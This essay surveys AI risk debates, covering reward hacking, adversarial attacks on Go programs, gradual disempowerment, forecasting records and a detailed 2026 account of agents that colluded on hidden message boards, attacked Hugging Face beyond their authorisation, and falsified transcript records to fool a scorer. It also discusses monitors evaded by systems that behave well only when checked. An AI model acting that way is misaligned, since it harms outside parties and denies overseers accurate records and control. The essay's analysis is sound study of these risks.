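The vase example is a small-scale version of the paperclip story. In both, the machine's objective covers one thing and gives no weight to anything else. The factory floor example illustrates the brittleness that Gary Marcus and Thomas Dietterich worried about.

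Amodei and colleagues conceded to the skeptics that researchers can study accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios can make discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. One of the two critics they cited for this was Ernest Davis, who later wrote *Rebooting AI* with Marcus. They also listed Oren Etzioni's 1994 paper with Daniel Weld among earlier calls for safety research. But they still worried about the long term, and expected these problems to get worse as agents became more capable and acted over longer periods.

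"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also answered an objection that came back in 2026, that a bad objective only shows that its designer was incompetent. The paper argued that the causes of bad objectives are general. For example, a robot can never see the whole office, so its designers have to reward it for what it sees, and it can manipulate what it sees.

### The boat that never finished

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, described a real case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for making progress around it. They assumed that a program that collected points would also race. Instead it found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished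 the race but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

Invented numbers show why circling wins. Suppose the course has 20 targets worth 10 points each and takes a minute to complete, for a total of 200 points. A boat in the lagoon hits three targets every four seconds, which is 7.5 points a second, or 450 in a minute. Circling is the better plan whenever:

points per second × time available > points along the course + bonus for finishing

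A bonus of 300 points makes racing worth 500, but that isn't enough if the game lasts two minutes. Circling then earns 900 points, so the boat goes back to the lagoon.

A risk score can go wrong in the same way. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the program predicted how much each patient would cost. Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, so the program rated black patients as healthier than they were. Obermeyer's group calculated that without this disparity, black patients would have made up 46.5% of those the program selected automatically, instead of 17.7%.

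In both cases people wanted one thing, scored another that was easier to count, and got a system that did well on the score. The stakes were very different, since one system ruined a race in a video game and the other steered sick people away from care. The hospital program only made predictions, and fairly accurate ones, while the boat tried one route after another until it found a way to score well without racing properly. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. A measure that works well enough under ordinary conditions stops working once somebody pushes hard to raise it. A critic of biased software and somebody who fears a misdirected superintelligence can therefore study the same fault. They disagree about how hard future machines will push to raise their scores, and about what those machines will control.

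### Beating a champion with bad Go

A highly skilled program can still be brittle. By 2022 the best Go programs, including KataGo, were far stronger than any person. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Go players objected that the first attack exploited a technicality in the scoring rules. The next attack, in early 2023, did not rely on that technicality. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

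The attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs can beat it. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around them, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, though a decent human player would see the danger coming. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

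Defending against the attack has proved hard. KataGo's developers added examples of it to the program's training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), along with two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against attacks the programs had already encountered. But each new attacker the team trained won between 78% and 91% of its games, usually with another version of the ring.

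This result is good evidence for what Marcus and Melanie Mitchell had said about narrow success, since a program can beat every champion without reliably judging something as basic as whether its stones are safe. It should also worry people who fear superintelligence, because safety training might leave similar weaknesses, and fixing known failures may not prevent new ones. It is weaker evidence that people could always beat a superhuman machine, because Wang's team played against a fixed version of the program and had as many practice games as it wanted.

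### From one system to a whole society

The Go programs could do nothing except place stones. Alan Chan and 21 colleagues looked at systems with more room to act in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They presented it at the computer science conference where Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender's group had presented "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Chan's group treated agency as a matter of degree and named four things that increase it:

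- The user says what to achieve but not how.
- The system acts on the world with no person in between.
- Its designers have built or trained it to pursue a measurable objective.
- It plans far ahead.

By this standard, a program that recommends whom to interview has little agency, while one that receives a budget and a sales target, and then hires, advertises and sets prices by itself, has a lot. The definition can be used without settling whether machines have minds, and Chan's group insisted that the builders of such systems remain responsible for them. The group expected some harms, including a gradual loss of collective control, to appear late and affect many people at once. Some firm skeptics make a similar distinction. Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, calls the idea that machines will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". Yet he compares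 chatbots to a dog that can bark but not bite, and considers agents different, according to *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026).

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh asks whether ordinary harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. In the usual story, which she calls "decisive", one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, typically a takeover by a superintelligence. In her "accumulative" story, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

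Suppose any one of five institutions, such as the courts, the press and the banks, could contain a crisis, and each has a 5% chance of failing when one comes. If the failures are independent, all five fail together about once in 3.2 million crises. If years of damage raise each chance to 50%, they all fail together once in 32 crises. The harms that cause this damage are all familiar from the literature on AI ethics. But Kasirzadeh's account doesn't provide a way to tell how close a society is to collapse, and societies also repair themselves, so the harms may not accumulate in practice.

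Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), described a route to catastrophe that requires neither a shock nor a machine that seeks power. One of them, David Krueger, had also worked on Chan's paper. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If taxes on work supply 80% of a government's revenue, a strike by half its workers cuts that revenue by 40%, and the government has to listen. If machines produce nearly everything and taxes on work supply only 10%, the same strike cuts revenue by 5%. Each company and country would have good reasons to replace people, since competitors that did so would pull ahead. People who had lost their economic power would find it harder to get laws passed that protected them.

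An obvious objection is that retired people produce little and still have a great deal of political power. Kulveit's group could answer that retired people won their rights while they were working, in states that needed most of their citizens. We can't infer from either point what happens when hardly anybody is needed. The argument also assumes that AI will do nearly all work more cheaply than people, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt will happen soon. But a skeptic who rejects every claim about what a superintelligence would want could still accept this argument, and Gebru and the AI Now Institute share the group's concern about concentrated power.

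### What the agents did in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was the first large case that all these accounts had to explain. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and submit hidden data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

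Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.
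- About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, so that they seemed to run one command while they ran another.
- No agent tried to tell a person what was going on, and only three to six even considered it.

The motive surprised the investigators. The agents had already found a shortcut to the correct answers, so they didn't need to steal them. But they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer reached by the wrong route. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 showed an interest in learning about that scorer. OpenAI was not using one, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

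This was reward hacking, as with the boat, except that the boat exploited a real gap, while these agents attacked an outside company to fool a nonexistent check.

Many of the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was not part of the job. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. One agent refused to take part. Another, which had found the stolen credentials that began the break-in, vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it counted as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the rest, and one of them reasoned, "We should obey collective."

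METR acknowledges the limits of its investigation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI to read most of them, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not sure they would have caught any. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions with METR. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which a reader would most need to know to decide who or what was at fault.

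### Three explanations

People have blamed the incident on the agents' training, on OpenAI's managers, and on the way everybody talks about it.

| Explanation | Where the fault lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Training produced agents that chase a score by forbidden means | Better training, and better ways to detect bad aims |
| Negligent security | Managers ran dangerous tests behind weak barriers and overrode alarms | Stronger barriers and legal liability |
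| Misleading talk | Words such as "rogue" present software as a rebel with a will of its own | Plainer language, and blame for the people who set the goals |

OpenAI moved towards the misalignment account. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it recalls that it first saw mainly a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went much further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that the agents seemed more than halfway to a complete takeover, if the starting point was the cheating she knew of from six months earlier. She fears that agents will next keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, draw in newer and stronger models, and weaken the monitoring while the company hands them more of its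 work. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up that hidden presence within six months.

Cotra compares how many agents cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived, and the jump on those measures is real. But nobody has a way to measure what counts as halfway to takeover, and the remaining steps would require agents to stay hidden from people for months. Misalignment doesn't explain well why these agents hardly tried to hide from people. It also fits poorly with the end of the attack, when the agents' access stopped working and two of those remaining noted that they would wait.

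Other incidents make that less reassuring. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German wiki and imitated its administrator's user name by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In a test at Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities and used them to persuade a real programmer to approve malicious code.

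Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, use a list of dates to argue that OpenAI was negligent. On 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules, and did not stop them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alarm revealed that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues link the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the June alarm, but METR's figures cover 8 to 13 July, after the restart. If anything, the correct dates make the decision to restart look worse.

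In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) cites a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Marcus wants the management replaced, and blames the company's greed and a government that did nothing to stop it.

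Of the three accounts, negligence is the best supported on why the attack was possible, but it does much less to explain why the agents attacked anybody. Nobody programmed them to break into Hugging Face, and their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, although Marcus writes that these agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". Nguyen and colleagues find no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, which is probably right in the sense that OpenAI could have switched everything off in May. But OpenAI wiped the old message board on 6 July, and by 8 July new agents had built others. The British case is also awkward for the negligence account, because an agent got away from a public institute whose job is to test dangerous AI. Even if that was negligence too, negligence would not explain why agents keep trying to do these things.

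The third group objects to the vocabulary. Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though it takes METR's findings seriously. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations", the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account dangerously misleading, and Marcus (2026) agreed in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth still accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing needed far better containment.

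*The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) argues that the agents were obeying rather than rebelling, because they had no goals of their own and broke out only to serve the one they were given. On this view, responsibility belongs to whoever set that goal. The agents did pursue the score as directed, but they disobeyed written instructions to get it. Obedience also doesn't explain why some agents ruined their own chances in order to help others, unless they had learned to treat messages from other agents as orders. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this.

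In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) makes a deeper argument. A truly general intelligence, Archer argues, would step back when a plan became absurd, whereas language models are "plot extenders" that carry on whatever story they are in. On this view, the incident shows the limits of their intelligence, not an excess of it. This explanation fits agents that spent days trying to fool an imaginary scorer. It fits less well with the agent that refused, or with another that recognised the problem and wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Archer could say that a model can produce such a sentence without reflecting on anything, but even if that is true, it did not make Hugging Face any safer.

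These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest, just as a car can have both bad brakes and an owner who ignored the warning light. Kapoor and Narayanan so took a position between the security specialists and the alignment researchers. The explanations conflict mainly about future cases, because if negligence was the only cause, a careful company can run stronger agents safely.

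### Errors that hide and harm that lasts

Whether that is true depends partly on how the errors arise. Suppose inspectors check one in ten of a system's actions at random. If the system makes 100 bad errors by chance, the probability that they catch none is about one in 38,000. But if it can tell which actions they will check and behaves well only on those, they will catch nothing however long they look. People who worry about unreliable machines mostly have in mind random errors, or shared faults like KataGo's ring, while people who fear superintelligence have in mind a system that behaves well only when it is checked.

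The agents of July 2026 were somewhere in between. Their errors were certainly not independent. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began. If each had decided independently, with a 5% chance of joining, about 27 would have joined, but at least 480 did. The agents were also strategic towards the scorer, and even tampered with the records it would supposedly read. They were rarely strategic towards people, but investigators later read those same records, so tampering meant to fool the scorer also affected the evidence people used. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

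The threat models also differ in whether people can undo the harm. Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that designers could usually correct reward hacking in simple systems without much damage. OpenAI could restart the boat race. Hospitals could replace a bad risk score, but they could not undo the years that patients had gone without care. In Kulveit's scenario, people could reverse almost any single step, but they would gradually lose the power to insist on a reversal.

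Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judged the immediate consequences limited but warned that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Even in this limited case, recovery was slow. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible and began shutting the research models down three days later. It found one last copy still running on 29 July, though nothing in the public record suggests that any model was resisting.

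## Forecasts about AI's abilities and who changed their minds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor admitted in September 2026 that they had underestimated how quickly AI would learn to hack. Other skeptics had made worse forecasts, and so had people who expected AI to advance much faster. The skeptics mostly misjudged what language models would learn to do, while the enthusiasts mostly got dates wrong, especially for machines that have to work in the physical world.

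### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni wrote an article for MIT Technology Review on how to tell whether AI is about to destroy civilisation. Miners used to take canaries underground because gas would overcome the birds before it harmed people. Etzioni named four developments that would give a similar warning of human-level AI, which he thought was still far off:

| Warning sign | State in late 2026 |
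|---|---|
| Programs that frame their own learning problems | Partly here: models help to build their successors, but people still direct the work |
| Self-driving cars | Partly here: Waymo sells driverless rides in some American cities |
| AI doctors | Partly here: many doctors consult models, but models rarely treat patients alone |
| Limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas | Here since 2019 |

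A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, "it" means the trophy, but if it is too small, "it" means the suitcase. Programs could already do this well when Etzioni named it as a warning sign. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and three colleagues reported that several programs had scored above 90% by 2019, close to the human score. They argued that the programs had done so without much common sense, so the test was a poor one. They may well be right, but it is easy to find fault with a test after programs have passed it.

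Etzioni also claimed that once a canary collapsed, people would have ample time to design off switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that preparation might take many years, and compared his plan to funding disease control only after an outbreak begins. Etzioni had likened preparing for an improbable catastrophe to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God. The response countered that people wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks than this one.

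Nearly seven years later, nobody has built human-level AI, so Etzioni was right that there would be some time before it arrived. But AI companies have not used that time well. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI took more than a week to find the last running copy of the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

### Walls, bets and scorecards

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his March 2022 essay in Nautilus, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and its supporters had found that these networks improved steadily as engineers made them bigger and gave them more data. Marcus replied that this observed pattern might not continue, and that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

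ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and the much stronger GPT-4 within about a year. The essay was wrong about what the technology would soon do. Marcus's complaint that bigger models were not becoming reliably truthful has held up better, since models still make things up.

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus proposed a bet on whether AI would pass three of five tests by then. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, but Musk did not take the bet. Marcus would probably have lost it. In a related question on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters put the chance that AI will pass more than two of Marcus's tests before 2030 at 96%.

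Marcus's next bet required AI to do harder tasks. Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and later worked at OpenAI, accepted it at the end of 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, some of which only exceptional people can do. If AI can perform eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs a chance of winning above 91% to come out ahead on average. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance.

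In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) counted "approximately zero" of the ten tasks as solved by September. That count now looks too strict. One task is to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and by November a model had helped write 17 million lines of such proof. But handling arbitrary proofs is a demanding requirement, and Brundage still needs seven more tasks solved.

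Steven Pinker's doubts are harder to score because he gave no dates. In February 2023 he told the Harvard Gazette that he would not have guessed that a system trained on patterns in text could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. He also said that when he asked ChatGPT whether a woman who was alive at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon had been alive at noon, it replied that it lacked the information. Current models answer this correctly, so the example no longer supports his doubts. He can still argue that they do not understand the answer, but then it is unclear what a model would have to do to prove him wrong.

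On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, which he grades every January. Many say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He expected no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, for example. Pessimism is a safe choice in such predictions, because a forecaster who names a year far too late can't be proved wrong until the thing arrives. Even so, Brooks's caution about cars and robots has served him well. He graded himself less strictly on AI. He had predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and in January 2024 he counted language models as fulfilling this prediction, though they are deep learning.

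Some skeptics did much worse when they made claims about business. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu checked Meta's accounts for *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and found that its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and even faster in the first half of 2026.

### The olympiad medal

The best-documented miss belongs to people who forecast for sport. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, invited them and a number of subject specialists, 169 people in all, to a tournament on threats to humanity. One question was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by 2025. It did so that July. The Forecasting Research Institute's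 *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to this and three other results:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

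Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The same improvement in language models explains all four mistakes, so they are not really separate. People who feared superintelligence were not confident that AI would win the gold medal either. In a 2021 exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance.

Across all 38 questions that had come due, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the specialists. Both groups were too hopeful about green technology, for instance. The institute found almost no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction. So the olympiad result is a good reason to distrust superforecasters on the pace of AI, but it isn't much evidence that their low estimates of extinction are wrong. A test limited to questions about AI might be more informative, and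 more of those come due in 2030.

### Machines that came late

The other side's misses are at least as large:

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and hire radiologists |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
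| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with a supervisor in each car |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Missed |

Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet Musk a million dollars against the last of these forecasts, and that an investor raised the offer to ten million. Musk never replied. In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Musk sells cars, robots and AI, and Marcus suspects that the forecasts help his share price.

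Careful forecasters often make smaller errors in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a test of fixing real software bugs. Some people expected the top score in 2025 to be about 90%, but it was about 80%. By late 2025, the three people from AI 2027 who signed the joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor all gave median dates for strong AGI later than 2027.

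Daniel Kokotajlo, who led that project, has a better forecasting record than the car makers. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, and much of it came true. It was mainly about language models, whose progress depends on data and computing power. Robotaxis also need regulators' approval and must handle unusual situations on the road.

### Seventeen million lines and a row of coffee mugs

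At a dinner on 19 November 2026, somebody asked Scott Aaronson whether AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The next morning he woke to the news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved it with the company's model Claude. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, borrows "stochastic parrots" from Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who used the phrase for language models. A week before the news, forecasters had still expected the proof around 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

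In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it brought AGI closer. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also depended on Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and on a library of two million lines of checked mathematics that people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have no comparable tools. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which amazed people but led to little.

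Yudkowsky thinks the proof is a serious warning. He wrote that for thirty years people had named this theorem as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that an automatic checker made the proof possible, but they disagree about how much of the world can be checked this way. Deep Blue is a poor comparison because its programmers built it only for chess, while the family of models that worked on the proof also writes software and English prose. Yudkowsky's view is supported by programming and hacking, which are largely testable, and Marcus's by work such as running a company or treating a patient, which is much less so.

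Four days after the proof, Google researchers published evidence of how uneven these abilities are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in sets of four close variants.

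The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and related variants. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading images, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues included only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

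The skeptics' case has weakened even on everyday reasoning. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions in plain language, used to say that ordinary people outperformed every model. Its organisers have now crossed out that claim, although their human score of 83.7% came from only nine people.

A score of 98% sounds dependable, but small error rates compound. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent:

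chance of success = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Real agents may do better because they can check their work. If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave a mistake uncorrected, and its chance of success rises to about 90%. Mistakes also cluster, and an agent that makes all its mistakes in a few jobs will finish more jobs than one that spreads the same number evenly. But an agent can only repair a mistake that it can see and undo. A model that has misread a picture may misread it again when it checks, and an agent that has sent money to the wrong account may not get it back.

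The Riemann proof shows how much checking can help. A program that made one mistake per million lines would have about a 1 in 36 million chance of writing 17.4 million correct lines in a row. Claude didn't need to be that lucky, because Lean rejects faulty lines and the model can try again. Lean is symbolic AI, so Marcus can fairly say that the neural-symbolic hybrid he recommended in 2022 works, though he had not expected the neural part to get this far.

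### Three who changed their estimates

Hinton publicly changed his mind in the spring of 2023. *Existential risk from AI* quotes him as saying that he had thought machines cleverer than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. Part of his reason was a difference between brains and computers. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking or writing, whereas a thousand copies of one neural network can each study something different and then share what they have learned directly, by combining the changes to their internal numbers.

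His view of whether people could control such machines had hardly changed. In 2015 he told Bostrom, in front of Raffi Khatchadourian of the New Yorker, that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. So the danger had seemed real to him for years, but too distant to act on.

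Yoshua Bengio's views changed more. In 2015 he had suggested that AI might hit "a kind of wall". In July 2023 he told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had believed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. He had already discussed AI's dangers in the 2019 exchange about the coffee robot. After 2023 he moved much of his research to safety.

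Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind within about a year. In June 2022 he published nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered with a date, and Hofstadter concluded that it was hollow. A year later he said in a podcast interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon leave humanity far behind. He still did not admire the technology, and that same summer he published a scathing account of GPT-4's attempt to write in his style.

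All three had been reassured because the danger seemed far off or the models were weak, and they lost that reassurance as the models improved. Pinker and Yann LeCun relied mainly on the belief that an intelligent machine would have no reason to dominate. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI is not evidence against that belief, so they could keep it without being stubborn. Marcus is between the two groups. He has accepted each new ability as it came but still doubted that the next one was close.

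### Eighty hours of argument

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people who work on or study machine learning, and 111 answered. Their opinions fell into two clusters, with one group seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other seeing it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought people generally overstated those risks.

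Many of the respondents did not know the arguments. Of them, 63% had never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" or had heard it but knew nothing more about it. "Scalable oversight", another term in the survey, is one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot. Of the respondents who knew this term fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

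Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Only about ten of the respondents worked on AI safety, and most of them came from one fellowship programme. Pinker and LeCun certainly know the argument and reject it.

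Field also tested directly whether reading could change experts' opinions. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a Wired article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 for each text, and they read for only a few minutes, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

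A much more thorough attempt had already failed. In the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion had not materially moved either side, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. So in the spring of 2023 the organisers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, gives their median estimates:

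| | Skeptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after it | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The third row is surprising because the two groups expected much the same progress by 2100 but still differed by a factor of more than 150 on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics also began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD study of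 debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly traces the dispute over extinction to different premises about cause and effect.

The participants could not think of any event before 2030 that was likely to close more than about a twentieth of the gap. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long chains of theory but said a demonstration would move them. The attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated, provided part of that demonstration, though the AI agents involved did not resist when people switched them off.

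Newcomers are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. The audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew the subject best changed their estimates least. The respondents had chosen to attend and answered right afterwards, so the change may not have lasted. Even so, their estimates changed more in one evening than the skeptical forecasters' did in eight weeks. The forecasters had probably heard most of the arguments already.

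### Does doubt make people complacent?

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton attacked what he called the "phony comforts" of AI skepticism. He argued that people enjoyed hearing that AI was fake and useless while evidence mounted that it was real and dangerous. His main example was Marcus. Newton conceded that Marcus did not quite hold that view, but said his arguments gave academic respectability to people who did.

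In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus repeated his argument that a stupid machine can be dangerous. He had always said AGI would come, but not soon. He also accepted Newton's practical point. He wrote that he would bet a lot that language models were reaching diminishing returns, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it", and that even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason to start work on a global treaty at once.

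This succeeds as a defence of Marcus's own record, since he had been demanding regulation for years. It does less to answer Newton's charge about his readers, which Field's survey gives some support. Experts who doubted that existing methods could produce AGI were more likely to call AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. But the correlation is moderate (−0.31), so many doubters worry anyway, and a survey cannot show that the doubt caused the lack of worry.

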